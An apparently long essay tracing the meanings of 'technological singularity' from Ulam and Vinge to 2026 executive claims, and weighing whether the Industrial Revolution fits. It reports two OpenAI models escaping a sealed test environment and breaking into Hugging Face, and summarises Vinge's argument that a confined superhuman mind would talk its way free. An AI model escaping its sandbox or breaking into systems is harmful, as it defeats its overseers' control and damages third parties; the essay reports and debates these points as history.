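# Was the Industrial Revolution a Singularity? The history and criteria of a contested term

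## What did Vinge mean by the Singularity?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical point in history when technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones, after which people's existing ways of understanding human affairs stop working. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word that meaning in the early 1980s and argued for the idea at length in a 1993 essay. Other writers have since used the word for quite different things. Some hold that the Singularity has already happened, and that it was the Industrial Revolution or the rise of capitalism. The strength of their case depends largely on what Vinge required of a Singularity, which he did not make entirely clear.

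The Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanised, fossil-fuelled production that began in Britain in the later eighteenth century and then spread. Capitalism is an economy in which privately owned firms produce for profit and most people live by selling their labour on a market. Either can exist without the other, so a claim about one does not automatically apply to the other, though people often conflate them because they developed together in Britain. Merchants ran firms for profit long before the steam engine, and the Soviet Union built a great deal of heavy industry without private firms.

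### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x approaches zero from the positive side. From the negative side, it falls without limit. It has no value at zero itself, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1, but it behaves normally everywhere else.

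Physicists met something similar in general relativity, Einstein's theory that mass curves space and time. When enough mass collapses into a small enough region, it forms a black hole. The equations give infinite curvature at its centre, which most physicists take as a sign that the theory fails there. Around the centre is the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot cross from the inside, so nobody outside can see what happens within. People who write about the technological singularity constantly switch between these two images, the place where the equations fail and the boundary that hides what lies beyond it.

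Vinge borrowed loosely from both mathematics and physics. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his slides for a talk to computer professionals, Vinge (2005) explained that nothing has to become infinite. He took from mathematics the idea of a place where the rules profoundly change, and from physics the idea that what comes after is intrinsically harder to predict than earlier technological advances were.

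### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's explosion

Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to human history before Vinge did. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with von Neumann, who had died the year before. They discussed the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These gave the appearance, Ulam writes, of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

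Later writers have relied heavily on that one sentence. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, does not put the words in quotation marks, and leaves it unclear which of the two men came up with "singularity". He also wrote the piece in haste to meet a deadline, as he explained when he sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957 (Ulam 1957). In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, however close one gets. (The blow-up of 1/x at zero is a much milder kind, called a pole.) Both men knew the term, and it would suit a future that nobody can extrapolate, but Ulam may have meant "essential" only in its everyday sense.

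Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody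 would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's argument that a machine could design a better one does not establish how much better the new machine would be, or how long the design would take. If each generation brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, and the explosion would die out. His conclusion depends on returns that do not shrink in this way, which his definition alone does not guarantee.

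I. J. Good begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He then asks who he is to guess what principles later machines, designed by other machines, will use. Vinge would give that question much more weight.

### The panel of 1982 and the column of 1983

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints in part under *Singularity*, he said it had occurred to him there that if people ever got a machine of human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and that the result would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

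Vinge met resistance at once. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, told him that he agreed with everything except the word. In an interview included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), published after his death, Vinge recalled that Moravec expected the transition to look smooth and intelligible to anyone taking part in it, and intended to take part. In an email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge also recalled that someone in the audience at the conference thought one version of the Singularity, in which people and their machines gradually knit together into a single global organism, had happened centuries ago. The claim that the Singularity lies in the past is therefore about as old as Vinge's use of the word.

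Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in an opinion column for *Omni*, a popular science magazine. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column under 1983 as his first attempt at the subject in print. *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, on the website History of Information, mistakenly dates the column to January 1993, only weeks before the famous essay.

In the column he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". (The image mixes the centre, where the equations fail, with the horizon, which hides the interior.) As evidence, he says that science-fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear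 war in between to hold progress back enough that the world stayed intelligible.

### The essay of 1993

Vinge made the full case in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

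Vinge names four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together become one superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Only one of these is an AI project in the usual sense, and Vinge did not think it was the easiest. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and expected it to be a much easier route because the hardest development problems have already been solved in human beings. He thought a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought the Internet was moving fastest of all the projects he listed and might bring on the Singularity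 first. This matters to anyone looking for a Singularity in the past, because on the network route the superhuman entity is made up partly of ordinary people, connected in the right way.

Vinge argues mainly by comparison with the rise of human life on Earth. Animals adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which works over generations as creatures live or die. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge then supposes that something could run such trials far faster than a human brain, and concludes that the era that followed would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from other animals.

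From there, he derives the runaway by applying Good's loop to progress in general. Smarter minds make progress faster, including progress in building still smarter minds, and each round takes less time than the last. Developments that people had thought were a million years away would likely arrive within a century. Vinge writes that there "seems no reason why" this should not happen, but he doesn't show that it will, and the gap in Good's argument remains. He also calls the process an "exponential runaway", which is imprecise because exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and never reaches a singular point (growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is hyperbolic).

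Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind running a million times faster than ours "weakly superhuman." He doubts that a dog's mind, however much it was sped up, would arrive at a single human insight in a thousand years of living. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in the quality of thought, not just its speed, and he believes the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about that difference.

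This is why he calls the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He admits that he has only analogies for what might happen a month or two later, or a day or two, and again compares it to the rise of humankind. Fourteen years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) was still writing that events after the Singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The reasoning behind the comparison seems to be that predicting a mind in any detail requires thinking of what it will think of, and nobody can do that for a mind that is far better at thinking.

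Vinge considers several proposals of his day for keeping superhuman machines under control. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested confining the machines and using their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Others hoped to build rules into the machine, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Vinge answers that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the dangerous ones. He also argues that if governments banned such machines, someone else would build them first. He rejects Good's idea that the machine could be a docile tool, saying it would no more be humanity's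 tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The story of the prisoner is the best of these, because a machine whose advice nobody takes is useless to its owners. The point about bans depends on how states and firms behave, and Vinge offers no historical cases to support it. He does leave people some influence. He writes that small things set off avalanches and that humans still get to choose the initial conditions.

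Vinge also gave dates, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The range depends on hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, there might never be a Singularity. The idea itself does not depend on the dates.

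### Why "normal progress" was not enough

Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence in the essay and notes that von Neumann even uses the word "singularity", but says he appears to be "still thinking of normal progress" and not of superhuman intellect. In the 2001 interview, Vinge acknowledged that the two ideas have much in common, since both end in a situation nobody can know in advance. But in Vinge's version, the situation becomes unknowable because technology has created something smarter than a human.

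This is a fair reading of a single sentence, in which Ulam mentions technology and the mode of human life but not thinking machines. But Ulam also reports that von Neumann turned late in life to a theory of automata and took a strong interest in the nervous system, so he could have had thinking machines in mind that day.

"For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge writes. Without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Here he cites Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who had argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress was nearing its end. In Vinge's scenario, hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because people cannot automate the increasingly complex design work needed for each new generation of chips. The world has some very powerful machines, but no superhuman intelligence emerges. People would probably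 consider this a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge notes that Stent himself had said the arrival of transhuman intelligence would be enough to invalidate his projections.

Ten years later, in notes to a reprint of the essay titled *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge added that people might have all the hardware they need and still fail to organise it into anything superhuman. He now considered this the strongest argument against a Singularity. He also proposed, half-seriously, a law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, so that every tenfold improvement in hardware would improve software by the same small amount.

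So Vinge's insistence on superhuman intelligence is partly a choice of definition and partly a claim about cause. He told Orban in 2008 that if nothing smarter than humans comes along, progress too fast for people to understand probably won't happen either. On this view, ordinary progress is limited by how much people can absorb. That is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong. If it is, a singularity of von Neumann's kind could happen without superhuman intelligence, and the Industrial Revolution becomes a serious candidate.

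### The restatement of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to define the idea more precisely. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited thirty-four people to comment, including Good and Stent. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. On 16 September Vinge summarized his position to Finney and colleagues in two points. He thought that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

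Vinge left everything else open, including what the world would look like afterwards. He sorted the possibilities into no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Hanson replied the same day, in some exasperation, that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. This disappointed Hanson, an economist who wanted a forecast he could test. His reply is still the clearest account of what belongs to Vinge's definition and what Vinge merely expected.

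Vinge's 2003 notes support Hanson. In them, Vinge writes that a Singularity could be a hard takeoff, which takes a few hundred hours, or a soft one, which takes decades, perhaps more than a century.

### Five conditions

Vinge's writings yield five conditions against which one can measure a historical transition. He treats only the first two as defining.

1. Superhuman intelligence causes the transition. There has to be a mind, or a system acting as one, that far exceeds the best humans at intellectual work, and the change has to come from it. This is defining: the "essence" in 1993, the "fundamental crux" in 2008. The candidate need not be a computer, given that one of Vinge's routes runs through networks of machines and their users.

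2. Prior understanding fails. People reasoning well with the best models of the old era could not have predicted the new one or made sense of it. This is defining too, and it is the reason for the name, though Vinge always derives it from superhuman intelligence. A transition that defeats everyone's models without any superhuman mind behind it would fit Ulam's sentence and miss Vinge's meaning.

3. The change is fast. This is an expected consequence. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the Singularity would "probably" come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and ten years later he allowed it a century or more.

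4. The scale is comparable to the rise of humans. Vinge expected this as well, and in 1998 he called a change on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human "very likely". The yardstick is a demanding one. A society could become many times richer and still fall well short of it.

5. Humans lose control. Vinge expected this and argued for it at length, but he did not build it into the definition. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans become their own successors, and he thought a soft takeoff would leave room for planning. He writes sometimes of a runaway that nobody can steer and sometimes of control passing to superhuman minds, which asks a good deal more of any candidate from history.

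## How did the word come to mean other things?

By 1998, five years after Vinge's essay, members of the Extropians mailing list were using his word for several different events. In an email debate with Finney and others, Robin Hanson complained on 11 September that lots of people expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. He said discussions broke up into lists of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism to improve. He tried to hold everyone to the opinions of Vinge, the person most associated with the word. He had left Nick Bostrom's argument about uploading (copying a human mind onto a computer) unanswered because he understood that Vinge had disowned it.

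Five days later Vinge wrote that he did not think he had written off uploading. He then ranked his scenarios, putting a very hard takeoff among finely distributed computer systems first and no Singularity at all second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a "gentle" takeoff in which people and machines merge into a global organism. Hanson gave up. Vinge would insist only on the superhuman cause and the failure of earlier understanding.

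Others on the list were less strict about the cause. Michael Lorrey suggested that a singularity is a horizon, the limit of what a given person can foresee. As people approach it, they become more intelligent and see further, so it recedes and they never reach it. By the same reasoning, internet society was already beyond the singularity for some people alive in 1998, who would find it "superhumanly incomprehensible".

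Vinge disliked this because "horizon" reminded him of earlier technological horizons, to which flexible human minds had adjusted. The word also suggested that the same people come out on the far side. He doubted they would, just as an embryo does not simply move along to become a child. Lorrey had kept the idea that understanding fails at a singularity, but he made "superhuman" relative to the observer. In his usage, every age contains a singularity for somebody, and the Industrial Revolution is one of many.

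### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and "its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, remarks that this is not entirely consistent with Vinge's original. That understates the difference, because Kurzweil's definition does not mention a superhuman mind.

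Kurzweil bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that capability grows exponentially because people use each stage of technology to build the next. Any single technique improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, as vacuum tubes did. Pressure then builds to replace it, as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube, and overall capability keeps growing. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence built that year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes another version of the forecast, in which people multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created.

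An exponential curve cannot supply such a date on its own. Something that doubles every two years grows thirty-two-fold in ten years, whether those years start in 1905 or in 2045. From any point on the curve, the climb ahead looks steep and the stretch behind looks nearly flat, and the apparent bend moves when the scale of the graph changes. Kurzweil gets 2045 by adding a separate threshold, based on a comparison with human intelligence. With a doubling every year, a millionfold gain would come ten years before a billionfold one, and the curve's shape gives no reason to choose one over the other as the threshold.

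Kurzweil keeps speed and scale from Vinge's five conditions. He expects superhuman intelligence, but as one product of a general acceleration that began long before computers. He largely drops the failure of understanding, since he dates the milestones (human-level AI around 2029) and describes life afterwards in some detail. He expects people to merge with machines, which is close to a route Vinge had allowed, so he does not expect machines to take control from people.

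Kurzweil's version spread, and Markoff (2016) wrote in the *New York Times* that the notion of the Singularity "is predicated on Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. He added that the law seemed about to stall. Kurzweil's forecast already allowed for this, since he expected chips to slow by about 2020 and some new kind of computing to take over. The objection is weaker against Vinge. He had used hardware trends to estimate when the Singularity would happen, and conceded that a halt in hardware progress might prevent it, but he also told the Extropians that some routes, such as biotechnology, depended on Moore's Law only indirectly.

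### Attempts to sort the meanings

Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided views of the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school, with Kurzweil as an advocate, holds that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, it holds that the curves are smooth enough to forecast when particular inventions will arrive. The Event Horizon school, where Yudkowsky places Vinge, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. In its strong form, it holds that you would have to be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, starts from Good's loop.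 In its strong form, it holds that each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence quickly rises to superintelligence.

The schools' core claims support one another, but their stronger claims tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the world of 2099 is predicting what the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that research will continue at a human pace after humans stop doing it. Yudkowsky called the usual mixture of these claims "Singularity paste". He was also impatient with definitions that had no implications. An old Extropian FAQ had defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow, and he asked what was supposed to follow from that.

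Yudkowsky identifies Vinge's meaning of the word as the original. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to the Intelligence Explosion school, and Vinge's 1993 essay supports this view, because the runaway process it describes is Good's loop. Yudkowsky's own school also holds that superhuman intelligence causes rapid change, but it allows that people may understand at least some of what happens.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers drew a further distinction between Good's intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a faster one. Yudkowsky had sketched a speed explosion in the 1990s, and Hanson quoted it to the Extropians. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as able as the researchers then take over the work. The first doubling takes two years,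 the next takes one, and the next six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), so speed goes to infinity within that time unless a physical limit prevents it.

Hanson objected that, as far as he knew, the doubling time of hardware had not shortened in proportion to the number of people working on it, and that doubling the number of researchers next year would not halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the sketch to illustrate positive feedback and did not think the scenario plausible as it stood.

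Either of Chalmers's explosions could happen without the other. Minds that only ran faster would have Vinge's weak superhumanity, and increasingly intelligent machines might still take twenty years to design each successor. Chalmers took the core meaning of "singularity" to be the intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion. He set aside a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence become infinite. His argument goes from AI at human level to AI above it, and then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows decades for each of these two steps.

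Chalmers keeps the superhuman cause, gives it a mechanism, and uses the mouse comparison to set the scale, but he relaxes the requirement of speed. The failure of understanding that gave the event its name belongs to the loose sense of the word, which he sets aside. Later philosophers have argued about the same idea. Riley Harris, summarising David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also describes the singularity in terms of repeated self-improvement.

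In the same year, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, surveyed the literature in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* and listed nine meanings of the term. He thought the main groupings were the ones Yudkowsky had named. Several of the other meanings don't require a superhuman mind. One is a phase transition, a shift to new forms of organisation. Another is a crisis in which society becomes too complex and interconnected to remain stable and has to start working differently. The list also includes the FAQ's point of fastest change and literally infinite progress, though Sandberg noted that few if any people find infinite progress plausible. The Industrial Revolution could qualify as a singularity under at least one of these definitions, but not under one that Vinge would have accepted.

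### The Singularity in the present tense

Since 2025, several heads of technology companies have announced that the Singularity is under way. In June of that year Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity is "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He does not define "Singularity". He also writes that people are only "close to building" digital superintelligence, so on his account the Singularity begins before the superintelligence that causes it exists.

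Altman says a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" has begun. Researchers use AI tools to do AI research faster, though no system rewrites its own code unaided. Robots that build other robots would add to the loop later. He expects living through this to feel "impressive but manageable", because people soon take each new wonder for granted.

Altman writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". An exponential does look like this from every point, including 1850, so the curve itself gives no reason to say that the takeoff has started now. When he discusses the loss of whole classes of jobs, he uses the Industrial Revolution as a guide and expects people to find new things to do and to want, as they did then. He is still using the models that Vinge thought people would have to discard.

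Of the five conditions, Altman keeps only scale, and only in part. He thinks the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time, although people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expects progress to keep accelerating, but gradually enough for people to adapt and stay in charge. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes him as hardly a disinterested observer and treats his essay, including its title, as partly meant to persuade.

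Journalists supplied the definition that Altman had left out. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, defined the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. A year later Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined the singularity itself in much the same way. Zahn was writing about an episode of the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way".

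Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" in response to a message about the break-in and other recent advances.

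Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the term has a precise meaning. They credit Vinge with defining it as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, so fast that humans can no longer predict or control the result. They find that today's systems neither improve themselves nor exceed human intelligence. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in, and people still start every round of training. They also argue that "surpass" makes no sense here, because human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale.

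Riemer and Peter's history is oversimplified. Vinge's definition covers biology and networks of people as well as machines, and he expected a loss of control but did not make it a requirement. Good's loop does not require a machine that alters itself while running. His ultraintelligent machine designs a successor, and a model with fixed parameters could do the same if it wrote the code and ran the training for the next model. Riemer and Peter are more convincing when they say that people still start each round, because that concerns who does the designing.

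Good's test didn't depend on how intellectual activities are ranked either, because a machine that beat the best person at every one of them would exceed humans under any ranking. Present systems fail that test if Riemer and Peter are right that AI is hopeless at some tasks any child can do.

Other critics chose different tests. Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, as well as escape the sandbox. Vinge had expected this but did not make it a test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, considered several definitions, including technology beyond human control, people merging with AI, a future nobody can foresee and Good's ultraintelligence, and thought that the world had met none of them. People could still shut the systems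 off, he wrote, and a human at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the break-in. He also complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had said what they meant.

Another announcement came in August, when Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had been operating on that basis since. They also called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that they had seen the number of companies incorporating through one of Stripe's services more than double, new sign-ups rise 50% in a year, and the median new customer of 2026 earn 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. These figures are striking for a payments company, but an ordinary theory of business booms could explain them.

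Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a fuller case to the International Monetary Fund on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology until humans struggle to keep up, and says this year brought convincing evidence that it has begun. He cites AI's part in attacking longstanding mathematical problems and the laboratory equipment that AI systems increasingly operate by themselves. As a measure for economists, he points to research productivity, which he says has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers grew. He expects AI to speed up the whole pace of science.

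Clark quotes Vinge on greater-than-human intelligence and on discarded models, but Clark's evidence falls short of what Vinge described. In software, the field where he thinks AI has gone furthest, Clark claims that it outperforms the vast majority of engineers, which is a weaker claim than that it far exceeds the best. He also urges his audience to use foresight and restraint so that humanity can share the benefits, which assumes that their understanding of the world still works. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful. He put humanity in the "foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity itself is still ahead.

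### Stretching the word

Altman, Clark and the Collisons keep AI as the cause but apply the word to change that is slower, smaller or easier to follow than Vinge had in mind. Others replace the cause. *The Singularity Has Arrived*, an article in the Australian church magazine Insights, suggests that society may have crossed a "cultural singularity", however advanced the machines are, because governments are rewriting laws and universities are redesigning assessment. Kurzweil had already replaced superhuman intelligence with general acceleration. Hanson later used "singularity" for a jump from one growth mode to the next, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi says that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution.

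When someone stretches the word by degree, one can ask how much faster progress has become or how clever the machines are, and the answer may change within a year. Replacing the cause weakens the argument more, because Vinge expected understanding to fail on the grounds that nobody can predict a much better mind. A writer who drops that mind has to give another reason, or show from the historical record that understanding did fail. Some avoid the problem by arguing that the superhuman mind was there all along, and if they are right, they have not stretched the word. Damien Sullivan told the Extropians in 1998 that organisations of people were already superintelligences, and the philosopher Nick Land identifies capitalism with artificial intelligence.

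There are good reasons to tolerate this drift in meaning. Vinge himself borrowed the word, and Ulam had used it earlier for something milder. Looser senses also allow comparison with the past. Economists can compare a jump in growth with earlier jumps, but there is no earlier case of superhuman AI. Specialists who need precision have coined narrower terms. *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and a "full-stack" loop that needs AI to improve chip production too. Altman's robots and chip factories belong to the full-stack loop, and one can discuss whether it will run away without first defining "singularity".

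The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a more interesting defence from Bostrom. Someone who falls into a black hole notices no change when they cross the event horizon. If the Singularity is like that, people who wait for an unmistakable break will recognise it too late. But physicists can calculate where the horizon lies from the mass of the black hole, so they can tell that an astronaut has crossed it even if she noticed nothing. Nobody has a calculation like that for AI, so the claim that we have crossed the line and everything feels normal would fit any day equally well. Quiroz-Gutierrez sees the same weakness in Altman's version, where each new capability could count as a sign that the transformation has arrived.

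The futurist Michael Anissimov, whom Danaylov quotes, complained that people were diluting a perfectly good concept. In the original, greater-than-human intelligence accelerates progress, with "no flying cars and other generalized future hype". Using the word more loosely would do little harm if people also weakened the conclusions they drew from it, but they tend to keep Vinge's. A finance minister who hears that the singularity is here could take it to mean that growth will be faster than the forecasts or that forecasting has become pointless, and she would need to prepare differently for each. Clark's evidence supports at most faster growth. This risk of confusion seems to me a stronger argument against the looser use than any argument for it, at least when speakers don't say which conditions they have dropped.

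The milder senses are also awkward for anyone who wants the Singularity to be happening now. Katherine Dee had argued that it has already been accomplished, and mentioned typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D renderings of her unborn children. Freddie deBoer answers her in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* with figures on infant mortality. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, compared with about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 now. American households spent about half their budgets on food in 1870 and about 15% in 1970. If a singularity is just a very large change in how people live, the century after 1870 deserves the name much more than the age of the iPhone does.

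## What is the case that the Industrial Revolution was a Singularity?

DeBoer's figures show an enormous improvement in how people lived, but they are not evidence that a new kind of being appeared. The earliest known claim that the Singularity has already happened was about such a being. An audience member at the 1982 AAAI conference thought it had happened centuries ago, as people and machines gradually merged into one global organism. In the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge called this the Metaman scenario, a name that came later, from a 1993 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock. Vinge does not say who the speaker was or what reasons he gave.

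*Mankind Unified, Transcended*, Moravec's review of Stock's book, starts with the first animals. About half a billion years ago, some single-celled creatures became so specialised and dependent on one another that they turned into many-celled ones, which outlive their cells and can do things no cell can. Stock thinks that advances in transport and communication joined human activities into a similar organism "in the last century". Road, rail and pipe carry its materials. Its memory is in libraries, data banks and people's heads, and mail, messages and travellers serve as its nerves. It acts through market, political and technical decisions that individuals make without seeing the whole. New devices and methods compete inside it, so it evolves, perhaps a million times faster than life does by natural selection. Moravec had already reached most of these conclusions himself and found the book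 convincing.

Vinge was open to the idea too. In his 1993 essay, he likened the growing Internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, but a million times faster and with people as the working parts. But he placed the result in the future.

A merger this gradual is hard to date. The speaker in 1982 placed it centuries earlier, while Stock's "last century" seems to mean roughly the hundred years before he wrote. Damien Sullivan told the Extropians in 1998 that the Singularity "happened already", and credited it to language, money, writing and law, all far older than the steam engine. A case that the Industrial Revolution in particular was the Singularity has to rest on things that arrived with it.

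### Shalizi's six checks

Cosma Shalizi made this case in November 2010 in a blog post of a few hundred words, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. He wrote that the Singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the close of 1918. (In relativity, an observer's past light-cone contains every event that could have affected them by now, so the title means that the Singularity is behind us.) He then lists six things people expect of a Singularity and answers each with "Check". He gives hardly any examples, but they are easy to find.

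His first criterion is technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses cannot extrapolate it far. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first to link two large towns by steam locomotive, opened in 1830. Twenty years later Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway. This criterion corresponds to Vinge's second condition, the failure of prior understanding, and partly to his third, speed. The railway figures support only the speed, because a boom can be very fast without surprising everyone.

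The next part of the case is a "profoundly dis-orienting transformation" of human ecology, mentality and social organisation. By the census of 1851, more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. Soot blackened the trees around Manchester, where a collector had recorded a dark form of the peppered moth in 1848. By 1895, about 98% of the peppered moths there were dark. These changes only partly meet Vinge's fourth condition, scale, because he expected a change like the one from chimpanzee to human. A Lancashire weaver of 1750 and her great-granddaughter in a mill town led very different lives, but they had the same kind of mind and could have understood each other.

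The third check is the annihilation of the old constraints of space and time. The Victorians described the railway and the telegraph in much the same words. News of Abraham Lincoln's assassination in April 1865 took twelve days to reach London by ship. The following year, engineers completed a lasting telegraph cable under the Atlantic, and messages crossed in minutes. None of Vinge's five conditions requires overcoming these constraints. Fast communication matters to him because it might let a network of people and machines act as a single mind.

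The fusion of humanity and machines, Shalizi's fourth check, looks closer to Vinge. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026) notes that three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence keep people inside the system, and finds them partly in line with the view that industrialisation fused human groups with complex machinery. Factory discipline is the obvious example. In 1823 the spinners at a cotton mill in Tyldesley, near Manchester, published the list of fines they worked under, which included a shilling for opening a window and another for whistling. But Vinge expected the fusion to make people superhumanly intelligent, and the mill didn't make its workers any cleverer. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson had compared the workshop to an engine whose parts are men, and wrote that manufactures prosper most "where the mind is least consulted".

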